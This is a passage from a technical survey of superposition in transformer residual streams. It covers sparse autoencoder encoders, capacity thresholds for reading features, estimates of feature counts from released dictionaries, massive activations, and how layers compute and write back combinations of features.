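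Reference dictionaries are rare, but GPT-2 small has one for a task in which the model must work out who receives something in a sentence. Shi and colleagues describe how Makelov and colleagues built it from average activations, using the task's known attributes. SAEs trained on sentences from the task performed almost as well as this dictionary when the researchers edited activations and checked the effect on behaviour. SAEs trained on general text did worse on every test, although they also received less tuning. The gap suggests that the training data strongly affect which directions an SAE finds.

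### Iterative encoders trained with their dictionaries

If the encoder and the dictionary limit each other, it makes sense to train an iterative encoder from the start. Vompa tested two designs. IHT-SAE starts with the estimates of a TopK encoder and refines them by iterative hard thresholding, with a learned size for each correction. MP-SAE, an earlier design by Costa and colleagues, uses a form of matching pursuit that doesn't refit the values it has already estimated.

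Vompa first trained both designs on synthetic data with 1,024 features in 128 dimensions and up to 49 active at once. The smallest active value was 0.1 before normalisation, and some tests added noise with a tenth of the signal's power. The F1 score measured how well each SAE identified the active features, combining the share of selected latents that were correct with the share of active features found. A perfect score is 1.

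The matched filter leaves a lot of room for improvement here. With ten active features, the true directions and no noise, keeping the ten largest readings gives an F1 score of only about 0.5 under the normal approximation, because many active values are too small to stand out from the interference. L1 minimisation with the same directions would exactly recover typical codes with up to about 26 active features. Vompa found that learned iterative refinement recovered features beyond the limits of a one-step readout.

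MP-SAE can find at most one feature per round, so with 32 active features and eight rounds its F1 score can't exceed 0.4. Choosing its number of rounds therefore requires a rough estimate of k, the number of active features. IHT-SAE can revise its whole list of active features in every round, so its number of rounds doesn't depend on k.

Vompa then trained the SAEs on activations from Qwen3-4B, a language model, and from CLIP, a model that relates images to text. Each SAE had four times as many latents as dimensions, with at most 32 active. The added loss measures how much worse the model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces its activations:

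| Encoder | CLIP, variance explained | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one step | 70.0% | 0.0558 | 0.0996 |
| IHT-SAE, 4 rounds | 75.1% | 0.0286 | 0.0976 |
| IHT-SAE, 8 rounds | 75.8% | 0.0226 | 0.1252 |
| IHT-SAE, 16 rounds | 75.8% | 0.0255 | 0.1318 |
| MP-SAE, 32 rounds | 76.2% | 0.0201 | 0.0414 |

On CLIP, both designs reduced the added loss by about half or more. On Qwen3-4B, MP-SAE reduced it by 58 percent, but IHT-SAE only matched TopK after 4 rounds and did worse after 8 or 16. MP-SAE's 32 rounds take about as much computation as 16 rounds of IHT-SAE, so more computation doesn't explain its advantage. But each SAE learned its own dictionary, so part of the advantage could come from better directions rather than better inference.

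### How activation sizes affect the choice of encoder

Vompa attributes the difference between the models to the sizes of their activations. A few latents in Qwen3-4B have extremely large activations, while activations in CLIP are more even in size. Matching pursuit handles such outliers well because it removes them first. IHT-SAE corrects all its estimates together, so even a small relative error in a very large activation can disturb the other estimates.

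If 32 active features have values that each equal 80 percent of the next larger one, the smallest is a thousandth of the largest. The ratio ‖z‖²/z_min², which sets the width a matched filter needs, is then about 2.8 million, compared with 32 for equal values. A matched filter could not identify all of these features at any realistic width. Matching pursuit can remove the large ones first, though the noise in real activations would probably still hide the weakest.

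Large activations also make variance explained a poor measure of SAE quality. On Qwen3-4B, every SAE in the comparison explained between 99.88 and 99.90 percent of the variance, yet the added loss differed by a factor of three. A few large latents probably account for most of the variance, so an SAE can reconstruct them accurately and still lose smaller features that affect the model's predictions.

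### Storage capacity and the limits of SAEs

In the synthetic tests by Barin-Pacela and colleagues, every method received the same activations. The oracle could read them, so the SAEs failed because the directions were hard to learn and their encoders were weak. The oracle's results, however, are evidence about capacity. With random directions, its accuracy rose sharply at a width of about 2k log(m/k), close to the width predicted by L1 minimisation theory.

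Language models have no such oracle. The stream may contain a feature that an SAE doesn't find. The number of latents doesn't measure how many features the stream holds either, since the researcher chooses that number in advance and an SAE can split one feature into several latents or merge several into one. Shi and colleagues cite a study in which SAEs whose directions barely moved from their random starting values scored close to fully trained ones on several standard evaluations. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that the learned directions are the ones the network uses.

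Overlaps between learned directions are ambiguous too. *Evaluating and Designing Sparse Autoencoders by Approximating Quasi-Orthogonality* (Lee, Davies and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained SAEs with a limit on the largest overlap, derived from the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma. For 16,384 directions in 2,048 dimensions, this limit is about 0.31, while the largest overlap among the same number of random directions is only about 0.13. Pretrained SAEs often exceeded the limit. Lee and colleagues regard this as a failure of the SAEs, but related features such as "Christmas" and "December" may have similar directions in the network itself. Either way, the overlaps show that theorems for random dictionaries don't automatically apply to learned ones.

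The gains from matching pursuit on real activations show that interference between learned directions affects one-step readouts, but they don't show that the network itself needs an iterative decoder. Unlike an outside observer, a network doesn't have to infer its dictionary from a sample of activations, because training adjusts the weights that write a feature together with the weights that read it.

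However, a single layer can't run a long search. Shi and colleagues describe an argument for simple encoders by Rajamanoharan and colleagues. If finding a feature takes an iterative solver, the model may be unable to use that feature, so a one-step SAE could be closer to how the network reads its stream. Rajamanoharan and colleagues did not test this idea. If it is right, an iterative decoder could find features in the stream that the next layer can't use.

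## What has been measured in the residual streams of trained transformers

To apply the capacity formulas to a real model, we need its width, the number of features it stores and the number active on a typical input. We also need to know how far its features depart from the formulas' assumptions of random directions, similar strengths and little noise. Only the width is known exactly. Researchers estimate most of the rest with SAEs, so the estimates depend on the SAE's training as well as on the model.

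### Feature counts in released dictionaries

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) is a set of SAEs for seven Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 language models. The dictionaries have 16 or 64 latents per dimension of the residual stream, and the encoder keeps the 50 or 100 largest readings for each token. Suppose we treat these latents as the model's features and assume random directions and equal strengths. The earlier thresholds for typical inputs then give the following widths:

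| Model | Actual width | Latents | Active | Matched filter needs | Lasso needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 50 | about 2,820 | about 1,160 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4,096 | 65,536 | 100 | about 6,000 | about 2,320 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 32,768 | 50 | about 2,710 | about 1,090 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 2,048 | 131,072 | 100 | about 6,220 | about 2,460 |

With 50 active features, the matched filter would decode about 99 percent of inputs in Qwen3-8B without error. With 100, the number of dimensions given by the formula exceeds the model's width, but the formula overestimates the requirement at this size. The normal approximation predicts about two errors per token, so the list of active features would still be nearly right. In the last row, the matched filter would miss about 25 of the 100 active features and wrongly detect about eight others. The Lasso would also fail there,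 although noiseless L1 minimisation would need only about 980 dimensions.

These calculations don't measure either model's capacity. The last two rows describe the same residual stream, and the required width more than doubles between them only because the trainers chose a larger dictionary and a higher active count.

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) offers an even wider choice of SAEs, which Google trained on its Gemma 3 models. The residual-stream dictionaries have about 16,000 to one million latents, with targets of 10, 50 or 150 active latents. Training penalized the squared difference between the actual count and the target. The matched filter's threshold is about 430 dimensions for the smallest dictionary and target, and more than 10,000 for the largest. The models with 270 million and 27 billion parameters have the same options, so the number of latents can't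 reflect how much each model stores.

Different groups also choose different dictionary sizes for closely related models. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) introduces dictionaries of about 16,000 and 65,000 latents for the instruction-tuned Qwen3-1.7B. *Qwen-Scope* uses about 32,000 for the base version.

Training a very large dictionary wouldn't settle the count either, because it may split one latent for dogs into several for different breeds.

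Retraining an SAE can also change its latents. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on ten language models, using different random starting values. Only 44 to 68 percent of the latents from one run had a match in another, where a match meant that the two directions had a cosine of at least 0.7. Two dictionaries of the same size can therefore differ in many of the features they are used to count.

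### Effective features

Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, proposed a count that depends less directly on dictionary size. They add up each latent's activation over many inputs and divide by the total for all latents, which gives latent i a share pᵢ. The number of effective features is

F = exp(−sum over i of pᵢ log pᵢ)

F is the exponential of the Shannon entropy of the shares. If 1,000 latents have equal shares, F is 1,000. With shares of ½, ¼ and ¼, F is about 2.8. Latents that are rarely or weakly active add little to F.

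Bereska and colleagues first tested the method on 100 toy networks with 20 features and five neurons. The estimates from SAEs correlated at 0.94 with those computed directly from the networks' weights. They then varied the dictionary size for a network with 64 hidden neurons, trained on a task with a limited number of meaningful features. With a strong enough sparsity penalty, F levelled off as the dictionary grew. With a weak penalty it kept rising, which they attribute to feature splitting. The method therefore makes the estimate less dependent on the trainer's choices, but not independent of them.

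One paper used existing SAEs with 32,768 latents each to estimate the number of effective features in Pythia-70M, a language model with 512 dimensions. The count was highest in an early MLP layer, where about 21,000 latents were active at least once. The paper's text gives an effective count of 5,600 for this layer, or about 11 per dimension, but a figure caption gives 10,000, or about 20 per dimension. The residual stream had fewer effective features than the MLP outputs, and attention outputs had the fewest. Across the layers, the count rose early, fell in the middle and rose again before a final decline.

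Bereska and colleagues interpret F as the smallest number of neurons that could carry the features without interference, but recommend using it for comparisons rather than as a literal count. F differs from the m in the capacity formulas, which counts every feature the decoder must distinguish. If one of 1,000 latents accounts for half of the total activation and the others share the rest equally, F is only about 63, while m is 1,000. F also ignores how many features are active together. It is the same for 1,000 equally used features whether one or 100 are active at a time, although a decoder needs a much larger width when 100 are active.

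The method gave more informative results when Bereska and colleagues compressed the residual streams of small transformers that reverse or sort short sequences, some of which were compiled from programs with Tracr. The compiled model for reversing sequences had 45 dimensions but only about 12 effective features. Compressing its stream to about 12 dimensions did little harm, but further compression ruined performance instead of producing superposition. They suggest that these tasks use most of their features on every input, and without sparsity none of the decoders can read more features than there are dimensions.

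### Overlaps in trained dictionaries

*Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* uses only the learned directions. It measures the average interference that remains with the best linear readout for a given dictionary and divides it by the theoretical minimum for the same m and d. A ratio of 1 means the dictionary reaches the minimum.

The seven random dictionaries in the comparison had ratios between 1.0000 and 1.0005, which confirms that a ratio near the minimum does not imply efficient packing. A dictionary that repeats the same d perpendicular directions several times spreads interference as evenly as possible and has a ratio of exactly 1, but it is useless because no decoder can distinguish features that share a direction.

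The paper applies the measure to 24 SAE dictionaries and to 16 matrices through which MLP layers write to the residual stream. All 40 had more interference than random dictionaries of the same shape, with ratios from 1.0055 to 1.2018. The highest ratio came from layer 17 of Qwen3-8B, while the same model's last layer had a ratio of 1.0178. The number of latents mattered much less than the layer. In Pythia-160M, increasing the dictionary from about 5 to 85 latents per dimension left the ratio near 1.07.

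A control experiment links the excess to what the models had learned. The research group EleutherAI had released two sets of SAEs for SmolLM2-135M, a small language model, both trained with the same method and data. One set was trained on activations from the trained model, and the other on activations from a copy with random weights. The random copy's ratios were between 1.0038 and 1.0065, and the trained model's ratio was higher in all ten layers. This is good evidence that SAE training alone doesn't cause most of the excess, though it comes from only one pair of models.

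An excess of up to 20 percent is modest. If all features shared it equally, a linear readout would need about 20 percent more dimensions for typical inputs. But the excess is uneven across features, and some of the affected latents may never be active, because the measure uses only their directions and not how often they are active.

The measure also can't detect a departure that could matter more, a slight tendency for features that occur together to point towards the same inactive feature. In the worked case, an average overlap of about 0.002 would make the interference from this tendency as large as the random interference, but would raise the average squared overlap among those pairs by only about 2 percent. To find it, we would need to know which features occur together.

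The same paper calculates a number of active features at which any linear readout with a cutoff must get at least one feature wrong on some input. This number is 13 to 45 for the released dictionaries, 4 to 40 lower than for matching random dictionaries. The *Qwen-Scope* dictionaries have 50 or 100 active latents, so a linear readout of them can be reliable only on typical inputs.

### Loss and model width

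We can also test for superposition without an SAE, by measuring how the loss changes as models get wider. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, studied toy models in which some features are much more common than others. When the models represented only the most common features, the effect of width on the loss depended on how quickly the features became rarer. When the models represented all features with overlapping directions, the loss was inversely proportional to the width for a wide range of feature frequency distributions.

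The second result follows because the average squared overlap is about 1/d, so doubling the width halves the part of the loss due to interference.

Liu and colleagues found strong superposition in four families of open language models, and loss fell with width in agreement with their toy model. Shi and colleagues report that the fitted part of the loss was proportional to the width to the power −0.91 ± 0.04. Doubling the width therefore reduces this part by about 47 percent, close to the predicted 50 percent.

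The comparison treats each token in the vocabulary as a feature and covers only the final matrix, which turns the last residual stream into predictions for the next token. This matrix has one direction per token, so it has far more directions than dimensions. The comparison doesn't measure how many other features the middle layers store.

The dependence on 1/d also doesn't identify a particular arrangement, since random directions and tight frames both produce it. In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, it appeared only once the width was large enough for every feature to have a direction of substantial length. If language models behave the same way, the result suggests they represent most of the relevant tokens rather than dropping the rare ones. However, larger models are usually deeper as well as wider, so it is hard to attribute the whole improvement to reduced interference.

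### Very large activations

McDougall and colleagues report that activation vectors vary in length by several orders of magnitude between layers and between parts of a layer. They therefore rescale the activations before training so that the same settings work throughout the model.

Within one layer, a few values can also be much larger than the rest. These massive activations often occur at particular tokens, such as the first one, and attract attention from later tokens. They can make most of the variance lie along a single direction, the first principal component. Delisle and Tan found the following shares in the middle layers of several models:

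| Model | Share of variance along one direction |
|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% |
| GPT-2 | 97.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.9% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 78.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 70.0% |

Removing the first token reduced the share in Llama-3.1-8B from 97 to 3 percent, but in Qwen-2.5-7B it stayed at 99.7 percent.

A component this strong would ruin a plain matched filter. If 99.9 percent of the variance comes from one direction, and that direction overlaps with the others as random directions do, it raises the average interference about a thousandfold. A corrected linear readout can remove this component, as it can the shared component in Garg and colleagues' construction, by giving up only one of several thousand dimensions. The correction can therefore be essential in a real stream, even though it hardly helps with a random dictionary.

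### The part that dictionaries miss

Massive activations also hide how much of the remaining activation an SAE misses. In Qwen-2.5-7B, Delisle and Tan's SAEs explained 99.96 percent of the total variance but only 67 percent of the variance outside the main direction.

Across the models tested, the unexplained share outside the main direction was 12 to 33 percent. Removing that direction before training and adding it back afterwards reduced this error by about a third in Qwen-2.5-7B, to roughly 22 percent, but by less than 5 percent in the other models. The dictionaries had only four latents per dimension and 64 active latents, and larger ones would probably miss less. Released SAEs vary in how much their total error understates the error outside the main direction. The share that Google's newer Gemma dictionaries miss is about 2.1 times as large outside that direction as it is overall, and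 normalisation makes the difference smaller in some other suites.

If the 64 active latents are equally strong and the unexplained remainder behaves like random noise, a remainder of 12 percent would add as much interference to a readout as about nine more active features, and a remainder of 33 percent as much as about 32. The matched filter would then need roughly 14 to 50 percent more dimensions.

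The unexplained remainder would limit recovery decoders more severely. If 12 percent is unexplained, the signal has about seven times the energy of the noise, and if 33 percent is unexplained, it has about twice the energy. Under the general bound of Fletcher and colleagues, no decoder could then work with much less than an eighth of the width the matched filter needs in the first case, or a third in the second.

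The remainder probably isn't pure noise, though. Delisle and Tan cite Engels and colleagues, who found that a linear function of the activation can predict much of an SAE's error. Some of the remainder could be features that a better dictionary would include. A recovery decoder could then subtract them, but the stream would also contain more active features than the SAE detects.

### Correlated, rare and curved features

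The random-dictionary model also assumes that every feature is equally common. In Pythia-70M, Bereska and colleagues found that the latents' shares of total activation followed a power law, so a few latents had large shares and most had tiny ones. McDougall and colleagues had to add a separate penalty on latents that were active too often.

In the toy networks of Guo and colleagues, common features tended to have longer directions than rare ones. Shortening a feature's direction has the same effect as weakening its activation, so a matched filter needs a stream about four times as wide to detect a feature whose direction is half the usual length. Rare features may therefore become unreadable well before the stream reaches the capacity calculated for features of equal strength.

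Correlations make it harder to say what a single feature is. Delisle and Tan cite a study by Gerasimov and colleagues in which many individual SAE directions changed between training runs, while the subspaces they spanned largely stayed the same. A group of related properties might therefore have a stable subspace without each property having a stable direction. The capacity formulas could still apply, but we would have to specify which directions to count.

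Some properties don't correspond to a single direction. Language models represent some concepts of time as points on a circle, according to work that Bereska and colleagues cite. If the 12 months are evenly spaced on a circle, neighbouring months have a cosine of about 0.87, so the matched filter for March gives 0.87 when the true month is April. A cutoff of 0.9 identifies the right month as long as only one is active, at full strength. When two are active, their sum can resemble a different month.

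We could count this circle as 12 features or as one feature with two dimensions. An SAE with a larger dictionary could also divide the circle more finely and learn more than 12 latents for it, even though the model stores nothing new. To estimate capacity, we need to know which combinations of months occur and how accurately later computation must distinguish them.

### The claim about sign patterns

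Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, propose defining a concept by a set of coordinates in the residual stream and the sign each should have. Each of the D coordinates can be positive, negative or irrelevant, so there are 3ᴰ − 1 possible patterns, excluding the one in which all are irrelevant. For Qwen 3.5-4B, with 2,560 dimensions, that is about 10¹²²¹. They argue that concepts therefore don't have to compete for perpendicular directions, although they say this doesn't refute superposition.

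The sign patterns come from passing each vocabulary token through the model with only a start marker, then grouping tokens with similar signs. This gave a catalogue of between about 81,000 and 682,000 concepts for each of four language models. The patterns carry information. In a test on Gemma 3-4B with isolated tokens from 153 concepts, they detected a concept slightly better than the best single SAE latent. Replacing every coordinate in the final layer with its sign also preserved 56 to 94 percent of the model's accuracy on a test of next-token prediction.

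This last result doesn't require a special code based on signs. If an activation's coordinates are roughly normally distributed, the vector of their signs has a cosine of about 0.80 with the activation, so replacing the activation with its signs weakens most dot products but doesn't eliminate them.

We could define as many labels as there are possible patterns, but we can't infer from that number how many the model can store together and read back. In the largest catalogue, from Qwen 3.5-4B, the median concept uses 137 coordinates. A stream of 2,560 coordinates can hold only 18 concepts of that size without overlap. With 50 such concepts active, each coordinate would on average belong to between two and three of them. When those concepts require opposite signs, the coordinate can satisfy only some of them.

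Nalagatla and colleagues support their claim that concepts don't interfere by showing that their concepts have almost no tokens in common. Token overlap measures whether the catalogue contains duplicates. To measure interference, they would have to activate several concepts together and check whether the readout still identifies all of them.

We can do this calculation for random sign patterns. Give each feature a random sign in every coordinate, add the patterns of k active features, and keep only the sign of each sum. An inactive feature's pattern agrees with the result in half of the coordinates on average. For an active feature, the expected share is about

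½ + 1/√(2πk)

With 50 active features, this share is 55.6 percent for an active feature. In 4,096 dimensions, the share for an inactive feature has a standard deviation of about 0.8 percentage points, so an active feature's expected share is 7.2 standard deviations above the inactive average. The ordinary matched filter, which also uses the sizes of the coordinates, separates active from inactive features by 9.05 standard deviations.

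Reading only the signs therefore has the same kind of limit as the matched filter, but needs about π/2 (1.57) times as many dimensions. The number of possible patterns, though huge, isn't used to calculate this limit. With a million stored features and a width of 4,096, the threshold falls from about 62 active features to about 41.

Results on ordinary text also fall far short of showing unlimited capacity. A passage that expressed a concept scored higher than one that didn't in 82 to 96 percent of comparisons, depending on the model. Even 96 percent corresponds to a separation of only about 2.5 standard deviations if the scores are normally distributed. A cutoff that detects half of the active concepts would then wrongly flag about 0.7 percent of the inactive ones. For 682,000 concepts detected this accurately, that would be about 4,500 false detections per token.

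## How transformer layers read from and write to a crowded residual stream

Each layer of a transformer reads the residual stream in a single step, so the network's own decoder is much closer to a matched filter with a cutoff than to the Lasso. Layers also compute new features from old ones and write them back to the stream. This takes extra width, and errors in one layer's output can affect every layer after it.

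### One read by one layer

An MLP layer first normalises the stream's vector, usually by dividing it by its root mean square. Each neuron then takes the dot product of the result with its own fixed input direction, adds a bias, and applies a ReLU or a smooth variant. A neuron that detects feature i is therefore a matched filter with a cutoff, except that its learned readout direction can differ from aᵢ. This matters most when the stream contains a very large shared component, because the readout direction can be perpendicular to that component. In many recent models, each neuron multiplies two linear readings, and the near-k² bound of Garg and colleagues doesn't directly cover this case. Neither type of neuron estimates the other active features and subtracts them.

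An attention head determines which earlier tokens to read from by projecting the current token's stream to a query vector and each earlier token's stream to a key vector, then taking their dot products. These vectors often have 128 dimensions. If the projection preserved all feature directions equally, 50 active features would cause interference of about √(50/128), or 0.62, on each reading, compared with 0.11 in the full 4,096 dimensions. A head can therefore compare only a small selection of features, and its matrices must filter out most of the others.

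The softmax function turns these dot products into weights that add up to 1, with most of the weight on the largest ones. This is more like keeping the largest readings than applying a fixed cutoff, but it still doesn't subtract interference. The head then copies a linear function of the chosen tokens' normalised streams.

### Recovery spread over several layers

Several layers in a row could read features more accurately than one layer could. A neuron that has detected a feature can write a negative multiple of the feature's direction to the stream, which removes that feature's contribution. The next layer then reads the remaining features with less interference.

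In the earlier matching pursuit example, a first layer with a cutoff of 0.8 would detect only feature 1 and subtract it. The readings for features 2 and 5 would then be 0.5 and 0.2, so a second layer with a cutoff of 0.3 would correctly detect feature 2 and reject feature 5.

An MLP layer has too few neurons to run iterative thresholding on all features at once. One round on a million features needs a million separate estimates, but a layer with four neurons per dimension has only 16,384 neurons at a width of 4,096. Once the layer writes its estimates back to the residual stream, they also share the same 4,096 dimensions again, so the next single-step read faces about as much interference as before. Recovery across layers would therefore help mainly if the layers erased features that later layers don't need, or moved a few very strong features into dimensions of their own.

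To show that a language model works this way, researchers would have to find neurons that cancel a detected feature and check that other features then become easier to read. GPT-2 small provides some evidence, described below, but only for a simpler operation, the removal of small errors.

### Reading pairs of features directly

A layer often has to detect a combination of features, such as "the text is a question" and "the text is about dogs". One neuron can detect such a pair by adding the two features' readings and comparing the sum with a cutoff between 1 and 2. Suppose each pair of features has its own neuron, so that the layer outputs every pairwise AND.

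Let σ = √(k/d) be the spread of a reading, and let s = √(2 log k) and t = √(2 log(m − k)) be the usual estimates for the most extreme active and inactive readings, in units of σ. Among pairs with one active feature, the highest sum combines the highest active reading, 1 + σs, with the highest inactive reading, σt. Among pairs with two active features, the lowest sum combines the two lowest active readings, each about 1 − σs. The cutoff must therefore lie between

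1 + σ(s + t) and 2 − 2σs

This is possible if σ(3s + t) < 1, or d > k(3s + t)². Li and colleagues proved that this threshold is sharp for random directions when all pairs share one cutoff. They also found the thresholds for a cutoff fixed at 1.5, and for the requirement that the expected number of wrong outputs go to zero:

| Requirement | Cutoff at 1.5 | Best cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Expected number of wrong outputs goes to zero | 16k log m (14,200) | 4k log m (9,800) |
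| All outputs correct with probability approaching one | 8k log m (13,000) | 2k log m (9,300) |

The formulas hold when log k is much smaller than log m. The numbers in brackets are the full thresholds for 50 active features out of a million, where log k is large enough that the four thresholds are much closer together than the formulas give. When log k and log m are nearly equal, all four thresholds are about 32k log k.

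The two requirements lead to different thresholds because the pairs share readings. In the worked case, about 50 million pairs have exactly one active feature, but their sums all use the same million readings. The expected number of errors depends only on each pair's chance of error, so it is the same as if the 50 million sums were independent. The largest of 50 million independent sums would exceed 1 by about σ√(2(s² + t²)), or 8.4σ. With shared readings, the largest sum exceeds 1 by about σ(s + t), or 8.1σ. This difference grows with t/s, and in the limit it doubles the required width.

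Li and colleagues demonstrated the gap between getting typical inputs entirely correct and keeping the expected number of wrong outputs low, using 1,024 active features out of about 5 × 10¹⁹². At one width, with a cutoff of 1.5, all 4,096 simulated inputs were entirely correct, but rare clusters of errors brought the expected number of wrong outputs to about 2.8 × 10¹⁹. If each feature belonged to only one pair, no readings would be shared and the two requirements would give the same threshold.

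The choice of cutoff matters more than the choice of requirement. In simulations with 1,024 active features out of about 10¹², the cutoff given by the formula for the best cutoff produced entirely correct outputs on 3,984 of 4,096 inputs, while a cutoff of 1.5 at the same width did so on only two. In the worked case, the best cutoff at the threshold is about 1.59.

### Recovering each feature first

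A network could instead threshold each feature separately and then combine the clean on-off values in another layer. This requires only the 3,243 dimensions needed to read single features, compared with about 9,300 for reading the pairs directly. At a width of 4,096, recovering the features first works with up to about 62 active features, and reading the pairs directly works with up to about 24.

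Direct reading needs more width because its cutoff must allow for several extreme active readings at once, while a single-feature cutoff allows for one. For pairs, direct reading needs between 1 and 4 times the width of single-feature reading, and this ratio approaches 1 when log m is much larger than log k. The ratio can be much higher for other combinations. Detecting whether at least one feature of a pair is active takes about 17,200 dimensions in the worked case, because two inactive features with high readings can look like one active feature.

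Recovering the features first takes one neuron for each feature involved and a second layer to combine them. Reading all pairs directly takes one neuron per pair, or about 500 billion for a million features.

A real layer computes far fewer pairs, so it needs less width. Suppose it detects 10,000 pairs, chosen without regard to which features tend to be active. On a typical input with 50 active features, only about one of these pairs has exactly one active feature. With a width of 4,096 and a cutoff of 1.5, the layer makes an error on roughly one input in 1,500. The error rate would be higher if the chosen features were active more often than average, which is likely for combinations that are useful to the model.

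### Sharing neurons among many pairs

Hänni, Mendel and colleagues showed in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) that a layer can compute all pairwise ANDs of its input features with far fewer neurons than there are pairs. Each neuron adds up a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it is active only when at least two features in its subset are active. To read the AND of two features, we average the outputs of all neurons connected to both.

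For example, take 10,000 features with five active at a time, and 40,000 neurons that each connect to a random 5 percent of the features. Any two features share about 100 neurons. If both features are active, each of those neurons outputs at least 1. If only one is active, a shared neuron is active only if it also connects to another active feature, and the shared neurons' average output is about 0.2. If neither is active, the average is about 0.02. Comparing each pair's average with a cutoff of 0.6 therefore classifies all 50 million pairs correctly on well over 99.99 percent of inputs, even though there are 1,250 pairs per neuron.

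In this example, every feature has its own input dimension. The neurons are much noisier if the features are in superposition. With 10,000 features stored in 4,096 dimensions, each neuron adds up the readings of about 500 features. The interference is about 0.035 on one reading, but about 0.8 on the sum.

For a fixed number of active features and a tolerance ε, Hänni and colleagues' theorems require a width of order log⁸ m / ε² when each feature has its own input dimension, and of order √m / ε², apart from powers of log m, when the inputs are superposed. Both results cover every input with up to k active features. Their abstract gives a higher power of m for superposed inputs, m^⅔, which matches their later result for deep networks.

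These growth rates are a poor guide to practical sizes. Shi and colleagues point out that log⁸ m is about 2.5 × 10¹⁰ for a million features if the logarithm is to base 2. That is only 20 times fewer neurons than one per pair, even before dividing by ε².

Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights makes all pairwise ANDs linearly readable. A linear probe can therefore detect a combination of features that the model never uses. They suggest that this could explain why probes can detect arbitrary combinations in language models. For the same reason, probes may be able to read far more features than later layers use.

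### Writing the results back

Later layers can use the ANDs that a layer computes only if those results also fit in the stream. With 50 active features, there are 1,225 pairs in which both features are active. If the layer writes all the ANDs along random directions, a later matched filter has to find those 1,225 among 500 billion possible outputs. By a formula of Li and colleagues, that requires about 151,000 dimensions, 16 times as many as computing the ANDs does. A layer can therefore write back only a small selection of the combinations it could read.

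Readings below the cutoff cause another problem if the layer doesn't set them to zero. In the example with 40,000 neurons, only ten pairs are fully active, but the other 50 million have small nonzero readings. The squares of these readings add up to about 43,000. If the layer writes them all along random directions in a stream of 4,096 dimensions, the interference on a later reading is about 3.2, almost three times the signal. Writing back only 10,000 of the pairs reduces the interference to about 0.05.

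Small errors can become large over many layers. If each layer tripled the error in its inputs, an error of 0.01 would grow to 0.27 after three layers and exceed a cutoff of one half after four.

Thresholding prevents this growth because clean on-off features have only two possible values. Two ReLU neurons can compute

2 · max(x − ¼, 0) − 2 · max(x − ¾, 0)

which is exactly 0 for any reading x below ¼ and exactly 1 for any reading above ¾. Errors smaller than ¼ therefore disappear completely. Features that vary in strength have no such gap between permitted values, so rounding them would also remove real information.

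Cleaning each feature in this way takes two neurons per feature, which is too many when features greatly outnumber neurons. Hänni and colleagues instead constructed a layer that cleans all the features together by rounding random mixtures of them. In a network of width d, this works for up to about d^1.5 features, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the initial errors are small enough. Alternating these layers with computing layers lets the network carry out a logical circuit with about d^1.5 features per step. The number of steps can grow as any fixed power of the number of features, and the result holds on all but a negligible fraction of inputs.

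Shi and colleagues call the supporting argument a proof sketch. The required width also includes a factor of k², which is already 2,500 for 50 active features, so the theorem doesn't give a useful number for a stream with 4,096 dimensions.

Cleaning also requires a margin between active and inactive readings. Hänni and colleagues describe a case where a cutoff detects each of two features correctly on every input, but the gap between active and inactive readings is tiny. In that case, no MLP layer can make the AND of the two features detectable with a linear cutoff.

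Hänni and colleagues cite what they call weak evidence for error correction in GPT-2 small. In experiments by Heimersheim and Mendel, small changes to an activation vector hardly affected the model's output, while larger ones did. Error correction would produce such plateaus, but so could other steps that saturate, such as the softmax in an attention head.

### Features that accumulate in the stream

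Even clean outputs use up capacity if they stay in the stream. Li and colleagues analysed circuits in which every gate writes exactly 0 or 1 times its own random direction. Until a gate makes an error, the stream is identical to that of a perfect run. Errors therefore can't build up gradually, and the probability of any error is at most the sum of each gate's error probability in a perfect run.

For single-feature reads with a cutoff at one half, the resulting sufficient width is slightly more than

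d = 8K log Q

where Q is the total number of reads in all layers and K is the largest number of active features in the stream before any read, including those left over from earlier layers. Suppose the stream starts with 50 active features, each layer adds 50 more, and every layer reads a million features. Before the 32nd layer reads, the stream holds 1,600 active features, and the formula gives about 221,000 dimensions. If the layers erase features that later layers no longer need, so that at most 100 are present at a time, it gives about 13,800.

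A network's usable capacity therefore depends on how long features stay in the stream. The formula assumes exact on-off outputs and exact erasure on a fixed schedule. Trained layers with ReLU-like neurons probably achieve neither exactly, so some leftover activity would act as noise.

### Limits on storage and computation

When the number of active features is fixed, the number of features a residual stream can store grows exponentially with its width. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that the number of features a network can compute grows much more slowly.

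Their upper bound comes from counting the possible tasks. Suppose a network must compute m′ ANDs, each on any pair we choose from m input features. With a million input features, there are about 500 billion pairs, so specifying each AND takes about 39 bits. The architecture is the same for every task, so the network's parameters must contain all this information. If the network consists of a constant number of n × n matrices with a constant number of bits per parameter, it has only order n² bits, so it can compute at most order n²/log n ANDs. The bound has the same form if the network may give wrong answers on a fixed share, below one half, of the relevant inputs.

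A standard MLP layer with a width of 4,096 and 16,384 neurons has about 134 million weights. At 16 bits each, they hold 2.1 billion bits, which by this count can specify at most about 55 million pairwise ANDs. If only two bits of each weight were usable, the limit would be about 7 million. At the same width, with 50 features active, the thresholds allow about 300 million stored features for the matched filter and 4 × 10¹⁷ for the Lasso. Doubling the width would raise these limits to about 5 × 10²¹ and 2 × 10³⁵, but would only quadruple the number of weights.

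Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the bound. These networks compute m′ ANDs exactly with order √m′ · log m′ neurons, keep both inputs and outputs in superposition, and can be chained without accumulating errors. But the construction assumes that at most two features are active. Allowing k active features multiplies the number of neurons by order k · 2ᵏ · log m, which is about 8 × 10¹⁷ for k = 50.

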